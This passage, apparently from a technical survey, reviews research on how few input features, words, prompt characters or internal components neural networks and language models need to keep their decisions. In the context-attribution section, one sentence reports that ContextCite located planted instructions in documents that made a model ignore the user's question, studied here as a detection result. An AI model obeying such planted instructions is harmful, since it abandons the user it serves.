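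The bound is sometimes of little use. In the voting model from the section on anchors, with 20 features and 12 votes needed, at least nine features have to change to change the output. No single feature or pair is decisive, so the bound is zero, although the region test over all values requires 12 features. Image networks at a small radius probably resemble this model, since changing the output usually takes slight changes to many pixels. Bassan and Katz tested digits that the network classified by a narrow margin, where one or two pixels are more likely to be decisive.

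For image networks, finding the true minimum usually takes too much computation, but comparing deletion orders shows that some sets are far from it. On the digit network with a radius of 0.01, Bassan and colleagues got sets averaging 231 pixels when they tested pixels for deletion in plain order, 176 when they ordered them by Shapley values (a common importance score), and 153 when they ordered them by sensitivity. The plain-order sets were therefore at least 50% larger than necessary on average. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, VeriX+ found smaller sets than the original VeriX, which shows that the original sets were at least 60% larger than necessary.

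Wu and colleagues suspect that their digit sets are close to the minimum, since a better deletion order hardly shrank them. This is weak evidence, because two orders can give sets of similar size that are both well above the minimum. Researchers could compute the minimum for the neural additive models in the first section, and there greedy deletion in plain order gave sets up to four times that size.

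Boumazouza and colleagues measured a smaller gap, the one between FAME's quick result and a minimal set. They reported an average distance of 44 pixels for the fully connected digit network and 104 for the convolutional one, but the final VeriX+ run removed an average of fewer than one pixel from the first network's subsets and about nine from the second's. The larger figures seem to include pixels that were still in doubt before that run.

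### Certified sets of words

For text, defining the region means choosing which words may replace each word. Wu and colleagues describe a 2021 approach by La Malfa and colleagues that mainly lets each word change to any of its k nearest neighbours. These are the words whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, are closest to its own. A set of words is sufficient if no combination of replacements for the other words changes the label.

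The number of combinations is finite but grows exponentially with the number of words that can change. If each word in a ten-word review has ten possible replacements and the search keeps one word fixed, the other nine can each take 11 forms, which gives about 2.4 billion versions of the review. A verifier can avoid checking each version by drawing a box around the embeddings of each word that can change and its replacements, then proving that the label holds everywhere in these boxes. The boxes also contain points that match no word, so the proof may fail even when the kept words are sufficient, and the search then keeps more words than it needs.

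The other option is to let embeddings move by up to ε, as with pixels. If ε is small, there may be no other word within that distance, and the proof then covers no real change to the text. Bassan and colleagues used this kind of region on a medical safety benchmark, and their sets averaged 6.67 features. The changes apply to a sentence embedding, so the features appear to be coordinates of that embedding, not words.

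### How large a network verifiers can handle

When free features can take any value in their range, proofs are practical only for very small networks. Gomes and colleagues used networks of three to eight layers with at most 16 neurons per layer. On a six-layer digit-recognition network with eight neurons per layer, they explained 20 images in 42 minutes, compared with two and a half hours for the 2019 method. They saved time by using quick bounds wherever these were enough and by simplifying the problem before passing it to the exact solver.

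Verifiers can handle larger networks when the radius is small. De Palma and colleagues tested two convolutional networks trained to resist small input changes. On colour images, the smaller has about 25,000 nonlinear activations, the units that make verification hard, and the larger has about 230,000. Boumazouza and colleagues ran FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, for which exact methods ran out of time or memory.

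| Network and data | Radius | Time per image | Average size | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller convolutional, digits | 0.25 | 45 minutes | 247.8 | 31.6% |
| Larger convolutional, digits | 0.25 | 4.0 hours | 452.0 | 57.7% |
| Smaller convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 2.5 hours | 461.0 | 45.0% |
| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 (0.063) | 7.1 hours | 730.7 | 71.4% |
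| ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 (FAME) | 2/255 (0.008) | 32 minutes | 547.6 | 53.5% |

The CIFAR-10 shares for De Palma and colleagues again depend on the assumption that each feature is one pixel. The averages cover ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one.

These sizes mostly reflect the limits of the verifier. In the four convolutional runs, it kept pixels only because it could not prove that they were safe to free, and it found no harmful change for any of them. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose letting undecided pixels vary in later checks, which makes harmful changes easier to find. For the smaller digit network, this method kept 255 pixels, slightly more than before, but found harmful changes for 160 of them and left 94 undecided. It took about 10 minutes per image instead of 45.

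The ResNet-2B figure comes from refining FAME's bounds repeatedly, which freed 476 of 1,024 pixels on average. A single round freed fewer than six. For the full pipeline, Boumazouza and colleagues report only 241 freed pixels, which would leave about 783 (76%) in the subset. They attribute the large subsets mainly to loose bounds, which get looser in deeper networks.

ResNet-2B is much smaller than the ResNet152 models in the ReX experiments, and none of the certified sets above comes from a transformer. For networks the size of ResNet152, a large certified set would give little information about the minimum size unless the verifier could also find harmful changes for most of the pixels it kept.

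## How many words text classifiers need, and how training changes the number

Many text models accept sentences of any length, so an experimenter can delete a word without choosing a value to replace it. Researchers were using deletion to count the words a classifier needs to keep its decision years before today's large language models appeared.

### Input reduction

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, which deletes the least important word of a sentence, runs the model on the rest, and repeats until a deletion would change the answer. A word's importance is the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing. The team estimated importance for all words at once from the model's gradient, much as Batched Gradient SIS does for pixels, and reported that the estimate picks the same words as testing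 each deletion separately.

Always deleting the least important word can miss shorter results, so they added beam search. At each step, the search considers deleting any of the five least important words. It considers fewer as the sentence shrinks, and when four or fewer words remain, it again deletes only the least important one.

They tested three tasks with recurrent networks typical of the time. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a photograph. After reduction, SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words, SNLI hypotheses 1.50 and VQA questions 2.30. These counts seem to treat a question mark as a word. If every hypothesis kept at least one word, an average of 1.50 means that at least half of them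 shrank to exactly one.

One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model gave the same correct answer when the question was cut to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying paragraph named the practice sites of two teams. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. The question then no longer identified the team, but the model's confidence barely changed.

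For each task, crowd workers answered 200 examples the model had classified correctly. One group saw the full sentences and another saw the reduced ones.

| Task | Human accuracy, full sentence | Human accuracy, reduced sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (overlap with the right answer) | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
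| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The drop is large for SQuAD, VQA and entailment but small for the neutral pairs, where people agreed with the official label only about half the time even with the full sentence. Workers had no clear preference between a reduced sentence and one with the same number of words removed at random.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training never teaches a network to be unsure about meaningless fragments, so the network responds to them confidently. Overfitting late in training does not seem to be the cause, because versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training gave similar results.

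The fragments also worked on a network with a different architecture, which made the same prediction on 81.3% of 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses. On CIFAR-10, a second network classified only about a quarter of the selected pixel subsets correctly. The SNLI result may be higher because SNLI has three labels instead of ten and the second SNLI network saw the whole premise. Shared quirks of the data may also help, since earlier work had shown that a model can learn SNLI from the hypotheses alone.

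### The part of the input that stayed whole

Input reduction shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or photograph complete, so the 2.27 words for SQuAD are not the size of a sufficient subset of the whole input. In the Tesla example, the paragraph has 30 words and the question seven. The model kept its answer when the question was cut to "did", but it still had 31 of the 37 input words, or 84%. The paragraph could perhaps be shortened too.

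Bassan, Eliav and Gur ran the SIS search on BERT, letting it remove any part of the text. The subsets it kept averaged 22.57% of an IMDB film review and 12.74% of an SNLI sentence pair. The IMDB share is several times the 2.4% to 3.9% that the same kind of search kept for LSTMs on beer reviews, though the models and data differ.

The SNLI figure is less reliable. When BERT's mask token replaced the other words, 97.9% of the IMDB subsets kept the label, but only 49.3% of the SNLI subsets did. The SIS search returns only subsets that pass its own test, so it probably used a different replacement value or a different rule for what counts as the same decision.

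### Programs

Researchers have also shortened source code, where they can check whether the remaining fragment still contains the evidence for the answer. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) uses delta debugging, which programmers developed to shrink files that crash a program. The method cuts the input into pieces and tests each piece alone, then tests the input with each piece removed. If the prediction stays the same for any of these versions, the search continues from that version. Otherwise it cuts the input into smaller pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining token would change the prediction, which is the same guarantee that SIS gives.

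In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), Suneja, Zheng and colleagues applied the same technique to networks that detect security flaws in C and C++ code. The two teams set different limits on what the search could delete.

| Task | Networks | Limit on deletion | Average share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for a Java method | Code2Vec, Code2Seq | Code must still parse | 62.4%, 61.2% |
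| Find a wrongly used variable in a Python function | Recurrent network, transformer | Every variable must stay | 93.6%, 89.4% of the other tokens |
| Detect a security flaw | Convolutional, recurrent and graph networks | Code must still compile | 38.8–45.9% |

The Java methods averaged 76 tokens, so the naming networks needed very roughly 29. The figures of about 90% for the Python task exclude the variables, which the search could not remove because the network answers by pointing at one of them. Counting all tokens, the reduced programs in both of Rabin and colleagues' tasks were between a fifth and a half of their original length.

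The search also keeps many tokens that the network may not need, because the shortened program must compile. For one dataset, Suneja and colleagues found 534 programs that the search could not shorten for the convolutional network, and 476 of them used Windows headers, which did not compile on the team's Linux machines. The three rows therefore do not show that detecting flaws depends on more of the code than finding a wrong variable does.

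In one of Rabin and colleagues' examples, the network correctly named an Android method "onCreate". The search, which could delete single characters here, reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. This removed everything specific to Android but left a call to another method named onCreate. The network's confidence fell to 46% during the search, then recovered to 86% after more deletions, much like the score in the beer-review example.

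Rabin and colleagues also found that they could delete almost the same share of the program for right and wrong predictions, an average of 62.9% for right ones and 64.8% for wrong ones. The image studies had found clear gaps, but in opposite directions.

Suneja and colleagues used a program checker to see whether the shortened code still contained the flaw. On a synthetic dataset of buffer overflows, their three networks detected 95% to 99.7% of the flawed programs, but only 58% to 63% when the team excluded detections whose shortened code had lost the flaw. On real projects from GitHub, the drop was about nine percentage points, from a detection rate of only 55% to 70%. Even where the search found a subset containing the flaw, a smaller subset without it could exist, so the lower figures may still be too high.

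Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, ran SIS on models for code search, code summaries and duplicate bug reports. The paper gives no average subset size. In one example, SIS reduced the query "Read a text file line by line" to the letters "red" and "lin". Models retrained on such subsets mostly scored within ten percentage points of the scores for full inputs. But as with the retrained CIFAR-10 networks, the choice of characters can reveal the first model's prediction to the new model.

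### A penalty for confident answers to fragments

Feng and colleagues then changed the training so that their models would be unsure about fragments. They ran input reduction on all the training examples and collected the shortest fragments. They then continued training the models to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards the model for predicting the correct label y for each ordinary example x. In the second, x̃ is a fragment and H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all answers. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

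| Task | Words left before | Words left after | Model accuracy before | Model accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.6% | 61.5% |

The SQuAD subsets more than doubled in size with no loss of accuracy, so two models can perform equally well on a benchmark and have very different subset sizes. Neither accuracy nor subset sizes improved when the team used randomly shortened sentences of the same length in the second sum, so the choice of fragments also matters.

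The reduced Tesla question became "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence in its answer fell to 52%, from 91% for "did". Human accuracy on the new fragments rose from 31.7% to 51.6% for SQuAD and from 40.6% to 51.9% for VQA. Accuracy on SNLI changed much less and fell slightly for neutral pairs. For SQuAD, workers preferred the new fragments to random ones of the same length more often than before (62.8% against 53.7%), so the improvement is not only due to the extra words.

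The penalty flattens the model's output on short fragments, so a different answer becomes more probable than the original one sooner and the search stops earlier. The longer fragments therefore do not prove that the model makes better use of full questions. The same doubt applies to the larger subsets from ensembles and input dropout on CIFAR-10.

### Models that select their words first

Other researchers build the selection into the model. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The generator reads the whole text and decides which words to keep, and the encoder makes its prediction from those words alone. They call the kept words a rationale. Nobody tells the generator which words are right. It learns from a cost that combines the prediction error with a penalty on the selection:

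cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped words)

The last term favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice that. At λ₁ = 0.0003, a ten-word phrase in the middle of a review adds 0.0042 to the loss, while ten separate words add 0.015. Keeping a whole review of 145 words would add about 0.044, roughly five times their encoder's squared error on full reviews. Extending a phrase by one word lowers the total loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than 0.0003.

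The rationale's length therefore depends on λ₁, which the researchers choose. For beer reviews averaging 145 words, they tuned it so that the rationales were "neither too long nor too short". The generator kept about 20 words (14%) for appearance and about 10 (7%) each for smell and palate. Between 80% and 96% of the kept words came from sentences about the right aspect. These rationales are two to five times as large as the median SIS subsets for beer reviews, partly because of the preference for whole phrases.

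In a test of finding similar questions on a technical help forum, a model that kept 11.6% of the words scored 54.6 on a ranking measure. The score was 53.0 with the full question text and 60.0 with the title alone. Dropping words can help when much of the text is irrelevant.

Later methods keep the design but change how the model learns to select words. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) reports lower prediction error than the original method on the same beer reviews, and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) applies the idea to transformers. Another method, L2X, fixes the number of selected features in advance.

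### Sufficient subset training

The self-explaining networks of Bassan, Eliav and Gur use one model for both jobs. It outputs a label and, for every feature, a number between 0 and 1. Features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the model then runs again on an input that keeps those features and has other values everywhere else. The training minimises three terms together:

loss = prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × cardinality loss

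The prediction loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The faithfulness loss is high when the second run gives a low probability to the label the model chose on the full input. The cardinality loss is the sum of the feature scores, so it pushes the model to keep fewer features. The team set λ to 1 and tuned only ξ.

The three variants correspond to the baseline, probabilistic and region tests, and differ only in the values the second run gives the other features. For the region test, an automated attack looks for the small change to those features that most harms the prediction, so the resulting subsets are not proven sufficient. In the table, the pass rate is the share of test inputs on which the subset kept the label under the same kind of masking as in training.

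| Data and network | Masking | Average size | Pass rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | Random values | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36 |
| Digits, small network | Attack | 1.42% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| Digits, small network | Zeros | 23.69% | 96.5% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Attack | 12.99% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Attack | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
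| IMDB, BERT | Mask token | 28.96% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| IMDB, BERT | Random tokens | 49.70% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
| SNLI, BERT | Mask token | 39.00% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
| SNLI, BERT | Random tokens | 53.69% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

Networks trained to give small subsets did not always give smaller ones than SIS finds in ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, SIS subsets averaged 0.87% of the image and survived the attack 84.6% of the time. On ImageNet, they averaged 0.15% and survived 77.3% of the time. The trained networks' subsets were larger on both image datasets and survived somewhat more often. They were also larger on both text datasets. Training gave smaller subsets only on the digits, with robust or probabilistic masking.

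The subset sizes for text may depend more on ξ than on BERT. On the digits, the team found that the subset size approaches 50% as ξ approaches zero, because the feature scores barely move from their random starting values around the 0.5 threshold. The subsets for random tokens, at 49.70% and 53.69%, are close to that 50%. The team notes that a larger ξ might shrink the text subsets but make them somewhat less faithful.

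### What a small subset shows after such training

When one network learns to select features and another learns to classify from the selection, the selection itself can become a code for the decision. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an example in which a selector reads a whole review, then keeps the first word if it classifies the review as positive and the first two words if not. A classifier can then recover that decision perfectly by counting the words, even if they are only "I" or "I bought".

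Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy for such models when the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the training penalises each extra feature. The best solution then never keeps more than one feature. For handwritten digits, the selector can assign a different pixel position to each of the ten digits.

L2X came close to this in practice. With one pixel per image, it classified 96.0% of digits correctly. The REAL-X team then trained a separate evaluator on random halves of the pixels, so it could not have learned the code. Given the same single pixels, the evaluator got 11.4% right, about the same as guessing. REAL-X trains the predictor on random selections instead of the selector's choices. Its accuracy was 93.8%, and 86.7% when the evaluator made the predictions.

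The selector can also leave out a feature that matters. In Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, the sign of one feature determines which of two formulas produces the label. The selector can use that feature to choose the inputs for the right formula, then drop it, because the predictor can infer the formula from which inputs were selected. L2X kept the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, while REAL-X always kept it.

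These subsets are sufficient for the predictor but not for the complete model, because the selector reads the entire input. In the review example, changing a word near the end could make the selector keep two words instead of one, which would reverse the label. A region test of the whole system might need most of the review. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also notes that a penalty on length does not guarantee that every selected feature is necessary.

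Sufficient subset training avoids part of this problem because the same network labels both the full input and the masked one. Its subsets preserve that network's decision under the masking used, however the network learned to choose them. The choice of subset could still encode the label, since training rewards any selection from which the network can recover its earlier label. The pass rates cannot rule this out, because the network that chose the subsets also labels the masked inputs. A small subset is therefore evidence about that network, but only weak evidence that an ordinary network on the same task has one too.

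Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg call rationales that carry a hidden code "Trojan explanations". According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), their alternative has the model classify the full text first, then adds words to a selection until those words alone lead to the same prediction.

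## How many tokens large language models need

A large language model writes text one token at a time, so an experimenter can choose how much of its output has to stay the same.

The narrowest decision to preserve is the next token. An experimenter can require the same top-ranked token, or require the model's probabilities for all possible tokens to stay close to their original values. If the prompt asks for a label, such as "positive" or "negative", the label is the decision, as it is for a classifier. Longer answers are harder to compare because different wording can give the same information. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", for example, match in content but fail a test of exact wording. Some experimenters avoid comparing texts by keeping the original answer fixed and measuring the probability the model assigns to it when part of the input is missing.

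### Sampling noise

Language models usually draw each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, but results can still vary between runs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) cites an earlier study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs with settings that should have been deterministic.

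Noise does more damage in a search than in a single test. Suppose a shortened prompt gives the original answer in half of all runs. A search that requires two matching runs accepts this prompt with probability 1/4. If it tries ten such prompts, it accepts at least one of them 94% of the time and continues from a prompt that works only half the time. Methods that read the model's probabilities directly avoid this problem but need more access to the model.

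### How much recent text a next token needs

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, used probabilities to measure how far back a model has to look to predict the next token. For a text s whose actual next token is t, they define the minimal context length as

MCL(s | t) = the smallest ℓ for which the model, given only the last ℓ tokens of s, ranks t first with a probability at least δ above the runner-up's

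They set δ at 0.2. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 55% and the next-best word 30%, the stretch passes. At 45% and 35% it fails, and the search tries a longer stretch. The team made the model ignore the earlier tokens instead of substituting a replacement value, and kept the remaining tokens in their original positions.

The models were LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The texts came from six collections. The Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages were up to 1,000 tokens long, and the US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters were 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long. The models predicted the next token at 10,000 places in each collection.

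Most predictions needed only the last 96 tokens or fewer (75–80% according to the paper's abstract, about 80–90% according to its results section). In a text of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, 96 tokens are about 1.5%. The number of predictions that needed a given length fell by a factor of roughly four to six with each doubling of that length for the short texts, and by a factor of three to four for the long ones. The pattern also held for seven other languages, for mathematical and medical texts, for Python code, and for reasoning text written by another model.

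These shares cover only predictions that the model got right and made confidently with the full text. Vakilian and colleagues excluded the rest because they wanted to study language, not the models' mistakes. The filter probably lowers the measured number of tokens needed, because hesitant predictions lie near a decision boundary, where classifiers usually need more of the input. It may also hide an effect of model strength, because a stronger model can correctly predict some words that depend on a distant passage, and these words drop out of the sample for a weaker model that gets them wrong. Llama models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters gave similar distributions, but that range is narrow.

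Minimal context length can also overstate how many tokens a prediction needs. The search never tried fewer than 32 tokens, so a word that follows from the previous three still counts as needing 32. The search also considered only unbroken stretches at the end of the text. If a prediction needs the last 20 tokens and a name that appeared 3,000 tokens earlier, its minimal context length is about 3,000, although about two dozen tokens might be enough.

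A model needs more text to give nearly the same next-token probabilities than to give only the same top token. The team's second measure is the length of the shortest stretch that gives nearly the same distribution over next tokens as the full text, judged by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. With a limit of 0.2, short stretches still dominated, though less strongly. With a limit of 0.1, the lengths were spread much more evenly, and in the shorter texts many predictions needed either very little of the text or nearly all of it. The spread was widest for sampling methods that draw from several probable tokens, because the probabilities of all those tokens have to match.

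An answer can need a long context even when most of its tokens need only a short one. If 80% of tokens need only the last 96, a 20-token answer has about a 99% chance of containing at least one token that needs more, assuming unrealistically that the tokens are independent. Later tokens in an answer can also rely on earlier ones. Once a model has written the first half of a name, it can often finish the name without the document that supplied it.

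### Delta debugging on a prompt

Researchers have shortened prompts while keeping the whole answer by using delta debugging, the method for reducing computer programs described in the previous section. It tries deleting large blocks first, which saves many runs when most of the input is unnecessary.

Suppose a prompt has eight sentences, and the model gives the original answer whenever sentences 3 and 6 are both present. The search goes as follows.

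| Sentences left | Pieces | What the search finds | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | two halves | neither half works alone | cut into smaller pieces |
| 1–8 | four pairs | no pair works alone, but the prompt works without 1–2 | delete 1–2 |
| 3–8 | three pairs | the prompt works without 7–8 | delete 7–8 |
| 3–6 | two pairs | neither pair works alone | cut into smaller pieces |
| 3–6 | four sentences | the prompt works without 4 | delete 4 |
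| 3, 5, 6 | three sentences | the prompt works without 5 | delete 5 |
| 3, 6 | two sentences | neither works alone | stop |

If the search remembers earlier results, this takes 16 runs of the model. Testing every possible subset would take 256.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour built DD-FSM, a tool that applies this search to few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples for the model to imitate. Their 1,749-character prompt showed a model how to turn a request for a Python function into a list of numbered constraints and a logical formula that joins them. Two test inquiries, each with two programming requests, came after the prompt.

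A shortened prompt passed if the model's formulas for both inquiries matched the baseline, and matched again when the tool repeated the run. If the model failed to produce two formulas, the tool marked the answer as lost. If the formulas differed from the baseline, or matched once and then changed, the tool marked the result as unresolved and kept the text. Unstable results therefore tend to leave the final prompt longer than necessary.

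| Model | Parameters | Removed at temperature 0 | Removed at temperature 0.5 | Characters left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 48.3% | 55.1% | 905, 785 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 63.5% | 72.8% | 639, 476 |
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 38.4% | 49.7% | 1,077, 880 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 billion | 70.4% | 55.7% | 518, 774 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 87.3% | 84.3% | 223, 275 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72 billion | 79.8% | 78.4% | 353, 377 |

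The average removal was 65.3%, which leaves about 607 characters. The paper also gives lengths in tokens, from about 29 for Llama-3.3 to 153 for Mistral-Small at temperature 0. These lengths imply seven or eight characters per token, roughly twice the usual figure for English, so they are probably word counts.

The search mostly deleted explanatory prose. It removed 72.6% of the notes on how one example request related to the next, but only 42.6% of the labels that number the requests and 45.5% of the constraints. The models seem to have needed the answer's format more than the explanation of it, which makes sense because the prompt mainly teaches a format.

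The search left the two inquiries intact, just as Feng and colleagues' input reduction left part of its input whole. The 607 characters are therefore not a sufficient subset of the model's full input.

The shortened prompts did not always keep working. The team ran each one ten more times on the model it was shortened for. Four of the six models matched the baseline every time at temperature 0, and three did at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, Mistral-Small gave one of the required formulas in only one run out of ten, although its prompt had passed the double check during the search.

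### Model size and transfer between models

Alfageeh and colleagues found that each additional 10 billion parameters was associated with 4.3 percentage points more removal, and that size explained 54% of the variation between runs. The evidence is weaker than 12 independent runs would provide, because the runs cover only six models, each measured at two temperatures. Some models also differ greatly from the trend. Gemma-2 allowed far more removal than Llama-3.1, which is almost the same size, and Mistral-Small allowed the least of all despite being three times as large as Llama-3.1.

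The paper attributes these exceptions to differences between model families, because a regression on family explains 91% of the variation. But that regression uses six categories for six models from four families, so each model has its own category. The 91% therefore shows little more than that each model's two runs gave similar results.

The team also gave each model the prompts that the others had shortened. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 pairings produced output in the right form, and these matched the baseline on 78.1% of the constraints on average. Counting the eight failures as zero lowers the average to about 57%. At temperature 0.5, 28 pairings produced output in the right form and averaged 75.1%, or about 70% counting failures as zero.

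Longer prompts generally transferred better. The prompts shortened with Gemma-2 and Mistral-Small at temperature 0 worked on every other model, with average matches of 96.7% and 88.8%. The much shorter prompt from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen failed on all five. At temperature 0.5, the same model kept about 50% more text, and that prompt worked on all the others with an average match of 93.4%. As with the CIFAR-10 pixels, the smallest subsets were partly specific to the network used for the search.

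These results all come from one prompt, two inquiries and one programming task. A prompt that explains a format redundantly is a good candidate for shortening, and there is no reason to expect that a contract or a patient's history could be cut by 65% as easily.

### Prompts rewritten to be shorter

Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, let a model rewrite the prompt as well as cut it. They used 60 open-ended prompts written by other language models, averaging 128 words, on subjects from mathematics to personal relationships. One method asks a model to condense the prompt. Another keeps a pool of the best short versions and asks a model for variations on them. A third fine-tunes a model to condense prompts.

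The search used BERTScore to decide whether the answer had stayed the same. BERTScore compares two texts using a language model's internal representations of their words. The search gave equal weight to a high BERTScore and a short prompt.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: length kept | Llama: BERTScore | Qwen2.5 32B: length kept | Qwen: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a condensed prompt | 8% | 0.88 | 17% | 0.89 |
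| Keep a pool and vary it | 4% | 0.89 | 19% | 0.90 |
| Fine-tune a condenser | 22% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.89 |

Four per cent of a 128-word prompt is about five words, roughly the length of a title. That can be enough to get an answer on the same subject, but a BERTScore of 0.89 is weak evidence that the answer is the same. BERTScores tend to cluster near the top of the scale, so even loosely related texts can score well. With equal weighting, the search can also select a shorter prompt that gives a somewhat less similar answer.

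The short prompts can contain words that the original did not, so they are not sufficient subsets. A rewrite can also condense several sentences into one phrase, which deletion can't do. In this study the smaller model ended up with the shorter prompts, the opposite of the DD-FSM trend. The two studies used different models, prompts and tests of sameness, so neither settles whether larger models need less of a prompt.

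### Which sentences of a document an answer depends on

Much of the text that language models read consists of documents, such as search results or reports, rather than instructions. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term context attribution for finding the parts of such text that led a model to write a particular statement. The features are usually sentences. The researchers delete a sentence's tokens and measure the probability the model then assigns to its original statement. A sentence counts as relevant if deleting it changes this probability by a factor of at least two.

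Often only a few sentences in a text were relevant to a statement by Llama-3-8B, even when the text had many. This held for both summaries of news articles and answers to questions. In one example, an answer about the weather in Antarctica depended mainly on two of the text's 98 sentences.

Deleting each sentence in turn takes one run per sentence. ContextCite usually needs fewer. It makes a number of versions of the text, each containing a random half of the sentences on average, and measures the probability p of the original statement for each version. It then fits the equation

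log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if not, and the weight w₁ measures how much that sentence matters. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, which suits a statement that depends on only a few sentences. For the 98-sentence text, 32 versions were enough. *AttriBoT* (2024) instead looks for cheaper approximations to deleting the sentences one by one.

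The number of relevant sentences can differ from the size of a sufficient subset. Suppose a document gives the same date in two sentences. Deleting either one changes nothing, so neither counts as relevant, although the model needs one of them. ContextCite would detect that the date matters, because both sentences are missing from a quarter of its random versions of the document. But it would probably give weight to both sentences, when one is enough.

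Keeping only the highest-scoring sentences and having the model answer again comes closer to testing sufficiency. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this for 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, Llama-3-8B was more accurate on average with the top 2 to 16 sentences than with the full text. On Natural Questions, it was more accurate with the top 8 to 128. A few sentences therefore often contain what the model needs to answer well, but the higher accuracy means that some answers changed, so the test does not establish how many sentences preserve each original answer.

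Sometimes one sentence is enough to control the answer. When instructions planted in documents made the model ignore the user's question, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in more than 95% of cases.

### Answers that do not come from the document

A model may also answer from what it learned in training, a case that *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines. Deleting the whole document might then leave the answer unchanged, so the smallest sufficient subset of the document would be empty. A small subset can therefore mean either that the evidence is in a few places in the document or that the model hardly used the document.

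Models often answer questions even when the documents they are given don't contain enough information. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 300 such questions and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the information was insufficient. They still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions, depending on the model. A search that checks only whether the answer stays the same could therefore delete the supporting evidence without detecting the loss.

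*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) avoids this by defining sufficiency without reference to the model's answer. Its method extracts facts from the retrieved text and applies if-then rules to them until nothing new follows. The text is sufficient if the answer is among the conclusions. For a question about where a film's director was born, a passage naming the director and another giving the director's birthplace are sufficient together, and both are needed. This set is minimal for the logical argument, but the model might give the same answer with less text, because it learned who the director was in training, or need more text to connect the two passages.

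### Components inside the model

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted how many internal components a transformer needs at one position to produce its next token. A component is either a single unit in a feed-forward layer or one channel of an attention head. The search keeps a set of components, sets the outputs of all the others at that position to zero, and checks whether the model still produces the same token.

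The search starts with components whose removal would change the prediction. If this set is not enough to produce the predicted token, the search looks for members that have lost their usual input and adds the components that supply it. Once the set produces that token, the search deletes every unnecessary member.

Oskin ran this on six models trained for the study and 12 existing ones of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, using predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%. Depending on the model, the median set had 2 to 21 components. It had eight in the main model, which has 46,080 components in total. Random sets of the same size never reproduced the token in any model, and sets of the components that contributed most did so for at most 22% of predictions.

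The search often failed. For a few predictions, the model produced the right token with no components kept. Oskin leaves these out of the sizes, and the table does not count them as failures.

| Model | Median size | Sets found | Failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 8 | 115 | about 13% |
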